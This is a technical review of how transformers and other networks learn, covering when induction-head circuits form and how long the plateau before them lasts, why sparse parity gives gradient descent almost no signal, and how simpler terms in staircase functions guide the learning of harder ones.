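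Induction heads failed to form, by the main measure, on one artificial dataset in which each token was independent of the one before it, apart from imposed repetitions. This was true even at the highest repetition rate. Learning ordinary dependencies between neighbouring tokens may prepare part of the circuit, but this is only a possibility, because some of these models showed partial induction behaviour by other measures.

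*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) followed three larger models through published checkpoints. These were Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion for each token. Xu tested them on random sequences containing A B ... A and counted a head as an induction head if it attended to B at least 50 times as strongly as it did to other positions on average. The circuits reached their final size of three to six heads within 6 to 25 billion tokens, which is about 2% of Pythia's training and less than 1% of the other two models'. At that scale, therefore, the mutual dependence of the circuit's parts delays its formation only briefly.

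These figures are upper limits because the checkpoints are far apart. OLMoE's first published checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, already contained the circuit. In Pythia, no head passed the threshold at 1.1 billion tokens, but in a separate measurement at about 2 billion, one head scored more than twice the threshold.

The number of induction heads then changed little, although many of the heads themselves were replaced. Of all the heads that were induction heads either when the circuit formed or at the end of training, only about a third were induction heads at both points. In OLMo, the difference came from heads that joined later. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads lost the induction pattern almost completely. At least one of them still contributed because it had switched to finding the earlier A, and removing it reduced accuracy. In Pythia, early heads that switched to attending to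 the first token no longer contributed. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found no such turnover in a model with 14 million parameters, where induction heads kept their role even when changes to the training data strengthened or weakened them. Xu had only one training run of each model, so another run might replace different heads.

His checkpoints also do not show which part of the circuit forms first. In Pythia and OLMoE, the first checkpoint with an induction circuit already had at least 30 heads that attended to the previous token.

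## The order in which an induction circuit is learned, and how long it takes

Simplified models can show which part of an induction circuit forms first. They also explain how learning starts if the previous-token head and the induction head depend on each other.

Learning starts because an untrained head averages the context, so its output contains a little of the right label. With N items and their N labels in the context, that label makes up 1/(2N) of the average. Similarly, the first layer's output at a label's position contains a little of the item just before that label.

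### From 19 numbers to three

Muşat and colleagues worked out how the circuit grows from this leak. Their network reads N item–label pairs, then one of the items again, and must output that item's label. Items and labels are new random vectors in every sequence, so memorizing earlier pairs doesn't help. The network has two attention layers with one head each and a linear output layer. They simplified the mathematics by having each layer append its result to the stream instead of adding it, and by replacing each head's separate query and key matrices with a single matrix.

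If the vectors have D entries, this network has 28D² weights, or 7,168 for D = 16. Muşat and colleagues proved that training changes them in only 19 independent ways, whatever D is. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that each step uses the gradient averaged over all possible data, and that rotating the items, the labels or the position vectors leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. These rotations then leave the average gradient unchanged too, and therefore also the trained weights. One or two numbers are enough to describe a block of weights that stays the same under every such rotation. The 19 numbers consist of three for the first layer, twelve for the second and four for the output layer.

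When they trained the network with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the weights had the predicted structure, and only three of the 19 numbers became large:

- γ, the output weight, sets how strongly the network outputs the label that the second layer retrieves.
- β, the matching weight, sets how strongly the final item attends to positions where the first layer has written the same item.
- α, the previous-token weight, sets how strongly each label attends to the item before it.

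These three numbers make up an induction circuit. When Muşat and colleagues trained only these three, the loss curve looked almost the same and the circuit formed slightly sooner, so the other 16 don't seem to help.

### A wait that grows with the square of the context

With only three numbers to train, the loss has an exact formula. It requires some further assumptions: the item, label and position vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, no token attends to itself, and the queried item belongs to the last pair. Let q be the share of the last label's first-layer attention that goes to its own item, and let s measure how strongly the second layer prefers that label:

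q = e^α / (e^α + 2N − 2)

s = e^(βq)

The right label then gets a share s/(s + 2N − 1) of the second layer's attention, and the loss is

γ²(s² + 2N − 1)/(s + 2N − 1)² − 2γs/(s + 2N − 1) + 1

The previous-token weight affects the loss only through q, and q matters only if β is nonzero. Neither attention weight matters if γ is zero. The order of learning follows from these nested dependencies.

1. At the start, γ grows at the rate 1/N, whatever the other two are doing. The network learns to output the average of the context. This takes a time proportional to N and lowers the loss by only 1/(2N).
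2. Once γ is close to 1, β grows at a rate of about 1/(2N²). Each layer's dilution contributes one factor of order 1/N.
3. The previous-token weight α grows at about β times the rate of β, so it hardly moves until β has grown.

Muşat and colleagues proved that the three weights always pass ½ in this order. The time to reach ½ grows as N for the output weight and as N² for the other two, up to constant factors. Their simulations also showed the same quadratic growth.

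The very strong gradient they describe for the previous-token weight takes time to develop. In their equations, it is weaker than the matching gradient at first. It becomes strong because a larger α raises q, which increases the gradients of both attention weights. The same process therefore produces both the slow start and the sudden finish, as in the product model.

Solving the equations numerically for N = 16 gives roughly these times, in steps multiplied by the learning rate:

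| Event | Time | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Output weight passes ½ | 11 | 0.977 |
| Matching weight passes ½ | 260 | 0.968 |
| Previous-token weight passes ½ | 450 | 0.966 |
| Loss falls below ½ | 625 | 0.5 |

Muşat and colleagues consider the induction head to have emerged when all three weights exceed ½. At that point, the right label gets 3.3% of the second layer's attention, up from 3.1% at the start, and the loss has barely changed. The loss is still about 0.94 at time 600, then halves within about 25 time units. When the number of pairs, N, is large, the drop comes at a time of about 2.5N², so doubling N roughly quadruples the wait.

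According to the equations, supplying correct previous-token attention from the start would shorten the wait before the loss drops the most. q is then 1, and the matching weight grows at a rate of about 1/N instead of 1/(2N²), so the wait grows only in proportion to N. With N = 16, the loss drops before time 30 instead of at 625. Supplying a finished output weight shortens the wait by only about 16 time units. The clamping experiments of Singh and colleagues can't test this difference, because their contexts always contained two pairs.

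Training can start from exactly zero only because the model has a single query–key matrix per head. If the query and key matrices were separate and both zero, neither would get a gradient. If they started with small random values, they would first have to amplify each other, which should add a factor of about ln(1/ε) to the wait, as it does in a product of two parts. The position of the queried pair also matters. If the pair comes earlier, its label averages over fewer tokens, which strengthens the leak from its item, but later labels also contain some of that item and compete for the second layer's attention.

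### Why some models give a different order

Each of Reddy's three nested logits corresponds to one of the three weights, and in his model, too, the output is learned first. When the list of possible labels is very long, the classifier's initial slope is about 1/(2N + 1), which is again of order 1/N. Reddy's model starts at a saddle when the context contains every possible label. This saddle never occurs in the task of Muşat and colleagues, because their labels are always new.

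In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) also found that the circuit forms from the output backward. They showed that three gradient steps can be enough to produce an induction head. A general reason to expect this order is that a later part can make some use of the poor input from an untrained earlier part, whereas an earlier part gets a gradient only through the later parts.

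In *How Transformers Get Rich* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), the order is reversed and the previous-token step is learned first, because the method trains the first layer to completion before training the second. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) also uses training stages fixed in advance. Such proofs show that gradient descent can build the circuit in a given order, but they aren't evidence that ordinary training follows that order.

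The order may be hard to see in an ordinary training run. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) tracked both attention patterns in a two-layer transformer in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, and both increased sharply when the network switched to using an induction circuit. The equations of Muşat and colleagues are compatible with this. In the example with N = 16, the matching weight is larger during most of the plateau, when both weights are small, but both grow quickly just before the loss drops.

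### Simpler solutions that come first

Averaging the context is almost useless when every label is a new random vector, but it can work reasonably well on other data. Gibson and colleagues trained their transformer on sequences from Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own table of probabilities. The network could predict the next state fairly well by counting how often each state had occurred in the sequence, and better by counting which states had followed the current one. The second method needs an induction circuit that averages over all earlier occurrences of the current state.

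The network started with the simple count. Its first layer spread attention almost evenly over the sequence, and an MLP turned the resulting average into a prediction. The next stage depended on the number of different chains in the training data. With many chains, the network switched abruptly to the induction circuit, at a time that didn't depend on the number of chains. With few, it memorized the chains and learned to recognize which one had produced the sequence. With an intermediate number, it first formed the induction circuit and later replaced it with memorized chains. Gibson and colleagues attribute the boundary between the few-chain and intermediate cases to a race between the induction and memorization circuits to form first.

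*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) had found the same progression from single-state counts to pair counts, and presented evidence that the simpler solution can delay the better one. But Wang and colleagues give a clear case where a simple solution comes first without delaying the better one.

Their network has two outputs to learn. One is a copy of the token two places before the last, which a head can find by position alone. This is a 4-gram rule, meaning that it predicts the next token from the last three. The other output is the result of an induction head. The numbers a/(1 + a) and 1/(1 + a) set the sizes of the two, so a large a makes the induction part small. Wang and colleagues proved that the second layer learns in four phases:

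1. The 4-gram loss falls by 99%, while the induction loss falls by less than 1%.
2. The induction loss stays on a plateau.
3. The induction loss drops suddenly.
4. Both losses approach zero.

For a sequence of L tokens and a small initialization scale σ, the plateau lasts for a time proportional to

(1 + a)² · L · ln(1/σ) / w²

where w is the strength of the matching that the target requires. Raising a from 1 to 3 makes the plateau four times as long, and lowering σ from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles it.

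The logarithm comes from the induction head's query and key weights, which behave like a product of two parts that both start very small. The positional head adjusts a single number, so its learning doesn't have this delay. The factor (1 + a)²L reflects how little the induction part contributes to the loss. Each output has its own head, and Wang and colleagues found they could analyse the two heads separately. The network therefore learns the 4-gram rule first because it is easier and contributes more to the loss, and removing that rule without changing the size of the induction part shouldn't shorten the plateau.

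In Gibson's task, by contrast, both solutions predict the same next state. Counting single states removes some of the error that would train the induction circuit, and it uses the first layer in a way that later has to change. Either effect could delay the circuit, or counting could help it by preparing the output layer.

The wait in Wang's formula grows with L, not L². This fits the calculation above for a network that already has its previous-token attention, but the cause is partly different. The target in Wang's theorem uses weak matching, so the induction output is itself close to an average of L random tokens and shrinks as L grows.

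### A search over positions

Part of the wait in all these results is spent searching over positions, which even a single head must do. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, give equations for heads that must find fixed positions among T tokens and transform what they find there. For one head and one relevant position, the value weights grow at a rate of order 1/T at first. Once they have formed, the attention score of the right position also grows at a rate of order 1/T and then speeds up. The wait is therefore proportional to T. An induction circuit needs two such searches, which gives the N² law.

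*The Emergence of Sparse Attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) studies the same single-head problem and also reports that repetition in the data speeds up learning.

Yüksel and colleagues focused mainly on models with several attention heads. In their task, the next token depended on the previous twelve, which were divided into three groups of four, and each group had a different influence on the answer. A one-layer transformer with three heads learned the groups one at a time, from most to least influential. All three heads first attended to the most influential group. Then one head moved to the second group while the others adjusted their values to compensate, and later another head moved to the third. When all the groups had equal influence, the network learned one first and then the other two together.

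The loss therefore fell in steps even though no group depended on another. Each group improves the prediction by itself. As in deep linear networks, the drops were separate because the groups differed in strength.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the context length directly in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used cellular automata, in which each row of cells is computed from the previous row. The rule is a lookup table that gives a cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. Each sequence followed one of 256 rules for 16 rows, and a four-layer transformer had to infer the rule from the earlier rows and predict the next cells.

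The plateau lasted longer when the rows were longer. With 512 cells per row, the network made no progress in 10,000 steps, although the rule was no more complicated than with four. When the researchers added a bonus to the attention scores of the right cells, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps at every row length. This is strong evidence that finding the cells was the bottleneck. Longer rows also meant fewer sequences per batch, which might have slowed learning too, but the bonus wouldn't have removed that slowdown so completely.

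They also changed how many times the network had to apply the rule between one row and the next. In most cases this recursive depth didn't affect the length of the plateau, and neither did the number of rules. Baherwani and colleagues counted the plateau as over when the loss first fell below 1.3, compared with 1.39 for random guessing among the four possible cell values, so the result is only about how long the network takes to make any progress. Longer chains of dependent steps could still take longer to learn fully, and the researchers expected depth to affect the total amount of training the task requires. More rows in the sequence usually lengthened the plateau, except that very short sequences gave too little information to identify the rule.

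Their second task shows that learning speed depends on the number of relevant positions as well as the length of the context. Each output bit indicated whether a fixed subset of the input bits contained an odd or even number of ones. Subsets containing about half of the bits were the hardest to learn. With 32 input bits, the network learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless each subset contained one bit or all of them. Again, a bonus for the right positions made learning fast. An MLP-Mixer, which learns a fixed matrix for combining positions instead of computing attention scores, learned this task about ten times as fast as the transformer. It did worse on the cellular automata, perhaps because it had to learn the same local pattern separately at every position. Baherwani and colleagues warn that induction heads may behave differently, because they must find positions by their content,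 while both tasks use fixed positions.

### Can a single head be abrupt?

A previous-token head performs a single task, and experimenters can train a network on that task alone. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, using a one-layer network that had to output the token before each position. They used a Bayesian theory to find the most probable attention pattern given the training data, based on how well each pattern fits the data and how many settings of the weights produce it. They described the pattern with two numbers, one for attention spread evenly over the whole sequence and one for attention to the previous token.

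With ordinary softmax attention, the most probable pattern was to attend evenly when the network had fewer than about 300 training sequences, and to attend to the previous token when it had more. At about 300 sequences, the two patterns were equally probable and those between them were less probable, so there was no gradual path from one to the other. Without the softmax, the network first learned to attend evenly and then smoothly shifted its attention towards the previous token. Training with Adam gave the same two kinds of transition.

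A head can therefore switch abruptly even when it doesn't depend on another part of the circuit. This makes a sudden drop weaker evidence of mutual dependence, but it doesn't replace the explanation of the long wait, because Lavie and colleagues varied the amount of training data, not the length of training. A jump in the most probable pattern is little evidence of how long gradient descent takes to reach it.

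### Chance and ordinary text

Muşat's model always takes the same time to learn the circuit, because it starts at exactly zero and averages over all the data, but real training runs vary. Baherwani and colleagues examined Pythia language models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten random initializations of each size. They gave each model a string of text followed by the same string without its last token, and looked for the first checkpoint at which the model's top prediction was the missing token. The times varied widely between models of the same size. All the models with 160 or 410 million parameters succeeded, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models also succeeded earlier on average.

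When the model began to succeed, the probability it gave the right token rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Inserting the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier model already had most of what it needed apart from those patterns. The heads included one that attended to the previous token and one that copied, and the model needed both. But the researchers chose the heads whose patterns had the largest effects when inserted, and the checkpoints were usually 1,000 updates apart, so the experiment shows what changed over that interval but not what had prevented the model from succeeding earlier.

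In Yüksel and colleagues' example, heads that start out exactly the same get the same gradients, so they never separate and learn only the most influential group. If the heads differ slightly, the differences can grow until one head diverges from the others. The researchers proved that heads starting within a small distance ε of one another stay close for a time that grows at least in proportion to ln(1/ε). Tiny random initial differences can therefore affect when the next stage begins.

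Extra heads can help, as in the product model. In both of Baherwani and colleagues' synthetic tasks, adding heads of a fixed size lowered the final loss. When they kept the total width at 128 and divided it into more, smaller heads, even 128 heads of size 1 could learn the subsets of bits, but heads that small learned the cellular automata much more slowly. They suggest that each head searches separately, so adding heads helps until the heads become too small to carry the information they find.

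Aoyama and colleagues found that model size had no significant effect on when induction heads form. This seems to conflict with the advantage of larger models, but the two studies measured different things. Aoyama and colleagues looked for the heads themselves, while Baherwani and colleagues required the right token to be the top prediction on a particular text. Even within one model, the time of success varied between strings. A model may have induction heads long before they are strong enough to outweigh its other predictions.

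The N² law also seems to conflict with Aoyama's finding that longer contexts make induction heads form after fewer updates. One likely reason is that a language model learns to predict every token, including those near the beginning of a text. The tenth token has only nine earlier positions to search, however long the sequence is, so training on long contexts always includes short ones. Muşat's network, by contrast, gets a training signal only at the end of the sequence. Another likely reason is that words in ordinary text tend to recur close together. Muşat and colleagues suggest that this clustering shortens the effective context, and that some ways of encoding position might do the same. In either case, the N that determines how long induction heads take to form in a language model would be much smaller than the number of tokens the model can read, but nobody seems to have measured it.

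## Sparse parity: a target on which partial solutions give no signal

An untrained attention head can start learning an induction task because the average of the context contains a little of the right label, but sparse parity offers no such start. The input is n random bits, each +1 or −1, and the label y is the product of k of them, so y is −1 if an odd number of those k bits are −1, and +1 otherwise. The learner sees labeled inputs and has to work out which k bits matter. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) compares the task to finding which k of n switches control a light bulb, when flipping any one of the k always turns the bulb on or off.

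Suppose that the first three bits are relevant, so y = x₁x₂x₃:

| x₁ and x₂ | Label if x₃ = +1 | Label if x₃ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | +1 | −1 |
| Different | −1 | +1 |

Every row contains one label of each kind, so someone who knows x₁ and x₂ but not x₃ can only guess the label. The same is true for someone who knows any k−1 of the k relevant bits. If the label were instead the majority of the three bits, x₁ alone would predict it 75% of the time.

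Nearly correct guesses don't help either. The guess x₁x₂x₄ agrees with the label when x₃ = x₄, which happens half the time, so it is no more accurate than a guess with no correct bits.

### Why averages reveal so little

A statistical query (SQ) learner sees only averages over the data, not individual examples. It chooses a function of the input and the label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average with an error of up to τ. Gradient descent works in much the same way, because each entry of the gradient is an average over examples. A batch of about 1/τ² examples gives that average with an error of about τ.

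Any two different parities have zero correlation. For example, x₁x₂x₃ times x₁x₂x₄ is x₃x₄, which averages to zero. The parities therefore behave like perpendicular axes and a query like a vector of length at most 1, so the query's squared correlations with the parities add up to at most 1. This means at most 1/τ² candidates can have a correlation above τ with a given query. For all the others, an answer that ignores the labels is within the permitted error. Each query therefore rules out at most 1/τ² candidates, and T queries are enough only if T/τ² is at least about the number of candidates, which grows as n^k when k is fixed.

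With 50 bits there are 230,300 candidates for k = 4 and 15,890,700 for k = 6. If τ = 0.1, each query rules out at most 100 of them, so the learner may need about 2,300 queries in the first case and 159,000 in the second. Each random example eliminates about half of the wrong candidates, so 25 examples nearly always contain enough information to identify the right one of the 230,300, but it is hard to find without checking them all.

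The lack of signal from partial solutions depends on both the target and the data. Adding simpler terms to the target can give a learner something to learn first. Parity curricula use inputs with unequal numbers of +1s and −1s, so individual relevant bits correlate with the label.

### Networks that learn it anyway

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of networks on sparse parity, with new examples at every step. The inputs had 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which k were relevant, with k being two, three or four. The networks included two-layer MLPs with 10 to 1,000 hidden neurons, single neurons with zigzag or sine-shaped activation functions, and "PolyNets", which multiply k linear functions of the input. They also varied the loss function, the distribution of the starting weights and the batch size, from 1 to 1,024.

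At least 20% of the 25 runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps for every combination of these settings and each of 15 network designs, at the best of four learning rates. Small transformers and the narrowest possible MLPs also succeeded, but only with batches of at least 16, and the transformers needed the Adam optimizer.

On these small problems, the number of steps grew roughly as n^(αk), where α is a small constant that depends on the network. This is near the SQ limit in that the exponent is proportional to k. The growth became steeper for larger n, so the results don't establish that ordinary training stays near the limit. In almost all the designs, error plateaued for a long time and then fell rapidly. The exceptions were wide MLPs with z^k activations, whose error fell steadily when batches were large.

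A random search over the candidates would also take about n^k steps, but several observations suggest that the networks weren't doing one. A search that tests one random candidate per step is more likely to succeed on the first step than on any later one, so a few of Barak's million runs should have finished almost immediately, but none did. The learning time also depended mostly on the starting weights. Runs with the same starting weights but different examples took similar times, which is odd if the network is finding the answer by chance. Finally, the networks became less efficient at larger n in a way that a random search shouldn't.

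### The Fourier gap

Barak and colleagues found a small signal in the gradient that identifies the relevant bits from the start. The simplest case is a single neuron with output max(0, w·x), all weights equal to 1, and a loss of −y times the output. The neuron is active when the sum of the bits is positive. The expected gradient for weight i is then minus the average of

y · xᵢ · (1 if x₁ + … + xₙ > 0, otherwise 0)

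If bit i is relevant, xᵢ occurs twice in y·xᵢ and cancels because xᵢ² = 1, leaving the product of the other k−1 relevant bits. If bit i is irrelevant, y·xᵢ is a product of k+1 bits. The gradient therefore depends on how strongly the neuron's activity correlates with a parity of k−1 bits when bit i is relevant, and with a parity of k+1 bits when it is irrelevant.

The neuron is active when most of the bits are +1, so its activity is a majority vote. Majority has a small correlation with parities of an odd number of bits, and this correlation is larger when the parity has fewer bits. These correlations are the Fourier coefficients of the majority function, and the difference between their sizes is the Fourier gap. When k is even and n is odd, the gradients for relevant weights are larger than the others by a factor of

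(n − k)/(k − 1)

With n = 51 bits, k = 4 of them relevant, the gradient is about 0.00115 in size for a relevant weight and 0.00007 for an irrelevant one. Barak and colleagues proved that the two sizes differ by at least 0.03(n−1)^(−(k−1)/2) if n is also at least 4k. Random starting weights of +1 and −1 change only the signs of the gradients. For odd k, both gradients are zero, so the neuron needs a bias term to break the symmetry.

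Detecting the signal takes many examples. An average over B examples has a random error of about 0.7/√B, so reducing the error to the size of the relevant gradients takes about 380,000 examples in this case, and about 94 million with six relevant bits instead of four. In general, the number of examples needed grows as n^(k−1). Each example contributes to n weights, so the total number of contributions is about n^k, near the SQ limit.

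With small batches, the noise is far larger than the signal at each step. But the noise changes direction from step to step while the signal keeps the same direction, so the relevant weights can slowly drift away from the rest. Barak and colleagues observed this drift during the plateau, and the loss began to fall only when the relevant weights had become larger than all the irrelevant ones. In experiments with a sine-shaped neuron, the Fourier gap also grew during training.

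Their proof for MLPs covers less than this. It requires starting weights of ±1 and a first batch of about n^k examples, which is large enough to reveal all the relevant bits in one step. After that step, only the second layer is trained. The proof shows that the initial gradient identifies the relevant bits, but it doesn't explain why batches of one example work. Barak and colleagues suspect that ordinary training becomes less efficient at large n because the weights and the signal both drift before enough examples have accumulated.

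"Hidden Progress in Deep Learning" analyzes the whole of training for a simplified PolyNet. The n bits are divided into k equal groups with one relevant bit in each, and the network computes one weighted sum per group and multiplies the sums together. When the loss is −y times the output, the expected gradient is zero for every irrelevant weight. Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other k−1 relevant weights, as the parts do early in training in the product model.

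The starting value ε corresponds here to the fraction of a group's length that its relevant weight accounts for. If all the weights start at 1, this fraction is 1/√(n/k), or 0.1 for four groups of 100 bits. After rescaling each group to length 1, the waiting time is about 50 units, as for four parts that start at 0.1. Barak and colleagues proved that for k ≥ 3 and exact gradients, the share of training this network spends with an error of at least 49% approaches 100% as the groups grow. The result assumes that the relevant weights start with a positive product. In half of all random starts the product is negative, and the relevant weights shrink at first.

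Parity can also make whole layers depend on one another. A three-layer network that squares its activations twice can compute a parity of four bits as a parity of two smaller parities. If its first layer trains alone, that layer's expected gradient is exactly zero, because the parity of four bits is uncorrelated with anything the layer can compute. When Barak and colleagues trained all the layers together, the network learned the task with up to 30 input bits from all ten random starts. Even before they had been trained, the later layers gave the first layer a usable gradient.

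### Width, data and luck

The cost of about n^k can fall on different resources. Edelman and colleagues express this as a single condition. Suppose that a network has r weights and trains for T steps with gradients accurate to τ. For it to learn every possible set of k relevant bits with a probability above δ, it needs

rT/τ² > ½ · δ · (number of candidates)

Adding weights, taking more steps, using more accurate gradients or accepting a lower chance of success can satisfy the condition. With 50 bits, 1,000 weights, τ = 0.1 and δ = ½, the bound is about 40 steps for k = 6 and 300,000 for k = 12. For k = 4 it is less than one step, so the bound is uninformative for many of the small problems in the experiments. It also allows for worst-case gradient errors, whereas the errors in ordinary training are random.

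One way to let a wider network learn from less data is to start each neuron with only s nonzero weights. With 100 input bits, four of them relevant, and s = 20, about one neuron in 800 will happen to have nonzero weights on all four relevant bits. Such a neuron has to pick out the relevant bits from 20 candidates rather than 100. The number of examples this takes grows as the third power of the number of candidates, so the neuron needs about 125 times fewer. A wide network is likely to contain a few of these neurons, and they can learn from a dataset that is too small for the rest.

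Edelman and colleagues tested this in about 200,000 training runs, using networks of 10 to 100,000 neurons and fixed datasets of 100 to 1 million examples. Wider networks succeeded more often, needed less data and took fewer steps, and sparse starting weights helped further. When the dataset was barely large enough for learning to succeed, networks often fitted the training examples long before they could predict new ones. In some cases, more data made success less likely.

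Barak and colleagues, by contrast, tried up to 3 million neurons and found that extra width soon stopped shortening training. A parallel random search would have kept getting faster with more neurons. Their result probably differs because their networks got new examples at every step. With unlimited data, an ordinary neuron can eventually find the relevant bits, so a lucky one helps less. Extra width still made very long runs rarer.

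Training can take few steps even when it requires a lot of computation. In *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024) used sign SGD, which changes each weight by a fixed amount in the direction set by its gradient's sign. Their version skips this update for weights with very small gradients and applies weight decay, which shrinks every weight at each step. In about half of the neurons, the update exactly balances the decay for the relevant weights, so they keep their starting values while the irrelevant ones shrink toward zero. In the other half, the starting signs don't match and all the weights shrink toward zero.

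This method takes only about k·log n steps, but each step needs a batch of order n^(k−1), ignoring logarithmic factors, so a short plateau can still require many examples. The total is also of order n^(k−1) examples, which matches the SQ limit, compared with n^(k+1) in Barak's proof. The activation function is z^k, so the designer has to know k in advance, and Kou and colleagues warn that the method may work less well if the relevant features aren't separate input coordinates. According to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), a lower bound of order n^(k−1) on the number of steps for k ≥ 2 is still a conjecture for ordinary fully connected networks with more general starting weights, and has been proved only under specific assumptions.

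### What the barrier doesn't cover

Parity is easy to learn by Gaussian elimination when the labels have no noise. If the bits and labels are written as 0 and 1, each label is the sum of the relevant bits modulo 2. Each example therefore gives one linear equation in n unknowns, which are 1 for relevant bits and 0 for the others. Solving these equations takes about n³ operations, whatever k is. With 50 bits, slightly more than 50 examples are usually enough. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) therefore adds noise to study a version that is hard to learn from final labels.

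Gaussian elimination fails if some labels are wrong, because the equations then contradict one another, whereas wrong labels only weaken averages. Researchers believe, but have not proved, that every algorithm needs about n^(ck) operations to learn noisy sparse parities, for some constant c. Barak's networks could still learn a parity of three out of 50 bits when 49% of the labels were flipped, so they were almost certainly not using an equivalent of Gaussian elimination. Gradient descent can in principle exceed the SQ limit, but only with very accurate gradients and a specially designed network.

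The number of candidates can also understate how hard a problem is. There are only 50 parities of 49 bits out of 50, the same as the number of single bits, but *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) proves that learning them depends on the starting weights. Two-layer networks can learn them perfectly from random starting weights of ±1, but with Gaussian starting weights, gradient descent of limited precision on the loss −y times the output fails.

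### Transformers trained on the final answer

A transformer has to find the relevant bits with attention, which adds a search over positions. Baherwani and colleagues found that their transformers had the most trouble with subsets of about half the bits. This fits the number of possible subsets of each size. With 32 bits, there are 32 subsets of one bit, about 600 million of 16 bits and only one of all 32.

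*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) provides less direct evidence. It reports that small transformers learned parity without writing out steps in 15 of 18 runs, but with dense supervision, which provides more targets than the final answer. With only the final answer as a target, transformers failed to learn a related two-valued "sign" task at sizes from 16 to 64, and accuracy was still between 46% and 51% after 120,000 steps.

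The theory is clearest when k is a fixed fraction of n. For this case, *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shows that iterative training with noisy gradients and no supervision of intermediate steps cannot beat guessing if the number of examples and queries grows only as a power of n. The parity of all n bits is a separate case because there is no subset to find. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) cites earlier work by Hahn and Rofin showing that the loss landscape for transformers is very steep on this task, and derives a much less favourable learning bound without intermediate steps than with them.

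These obstacles make parity hard to learn, but a transformer can still compute it. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer learns a hidden parity with written-out steps, and that it gives the answer directly after training gradually removes those steps.

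## When simple terms of a function guide the learning of complex ones

A parity gives a learner nothing to start from, but adding simpler terms to the target can change this. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare two functions of the same three bits:

x₁x₂x₃ and x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

Every input bit is again +1 or −1 at random, and the learner doesn't know which three of the d bits matter. A method with fixed features, such as a kernel method, needs at least order d³ examples to learn either function. A two-layer network trained by gradient descent can learn the second function from order d examples, but not the first.

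The second function outputs a number between −3 and 3 rather than a two-valued label. Its three terms are uncorrelated and contribute equally to its variance, so a network that learns only x₁ removes a third of the squared error.

### How each term helps with the next

Consider a neuron that outputs σ(w·x), where σ is its activation function and all its weights are close to zero. While the network's output is small, gradient descent changes the weight wᵢ at a rate proportional to the average of

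y · xᵢ · σ′(w·x)

For small weights, σ′(w·x) is roughly a constant plus multiples of w·x, (w·x)² and so on. With y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, the three relevant weights then grow one after another:

1. For w₁, y·x₁ = 1 + x₂ + x₂x₃. Because of the 1, w₁ grows at a constant rate from the first step.
2. For w₂, y·x₂ = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₃, which averages to zero as long as σ′ is constant. Once w₁ has grown, σ′(w·x) varies with x₁, and w₂ gets a gradient proportional to w₁.
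3. For w₃, y·x₃ = x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₁x₂x₃. The term x₁x₂ produces a gradient proportional to w₁w₂, so w₃ grows once both of the others have.

If we set the constants to 1 and start all the weights at zero, these rates give w₁ = t, w₂ = t²/2 and w₃ = t⁴/8 early in training. At t = 0.5 the weights are 0.5, 0.125 and about 0.008. Irrelevant weights stay small because each one's gradient has the weight's own tiny value as a factor.

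When the target is x₁x₂x₃ alone, y·x₁ = x₂x₃, and the gradient for w₁ is proportional to w₂w₃. Likewise, the gradients for w₂ and w₃ are each proportional to the product of the other two weights, so this is the product model with three parts.

The target x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ is an intermediate case. Here w₁ grows immediately, but w₂ and w₃ get gradients proportional to w₁(w₂ + w₃), so they have to amplify each other, as the weights do when the target is a product of two parts.

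Abbe and colleagues trained a network of 100 neurons on a similar sum with four terms, using inputs of 100 bits. The network learned the terms from lowest degree to highest, and equations for an infinitely wide network and infinitely many inputs predicted its progress closely.

### Staircases and leaps

*The staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2021) introduced the general idea. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) restates the exact definition, in which a function has the staircase property if every term with two or more variables contains another term of the function with exactly one variable fewer. The merged-staircase property is weaker and requires only that we can order the terms so that each adds at most one new variable. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ has the merged-staircase property but lacks the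 staircase property because it has no term with three variables.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extended this to functions with larger leaps. The leap L of a function is the largest number of new variables that any term adds when the terms are ordered to make this number as small as possible. A function has the merged-staircase property if its leap is 1.

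They conjecture that online SGD, which uses a new example at each step, needs about d^max(L−1, 1) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, and therefore the same number of examples. The table gives the order of magnitude for d = 100.

| Target | New variables in each term | Leap | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 100 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1, 2 | 2 | 100, times a logarithmic factor |
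| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 3 | 10,000 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅ | 1, 4 | 4 | 1,000,000 |

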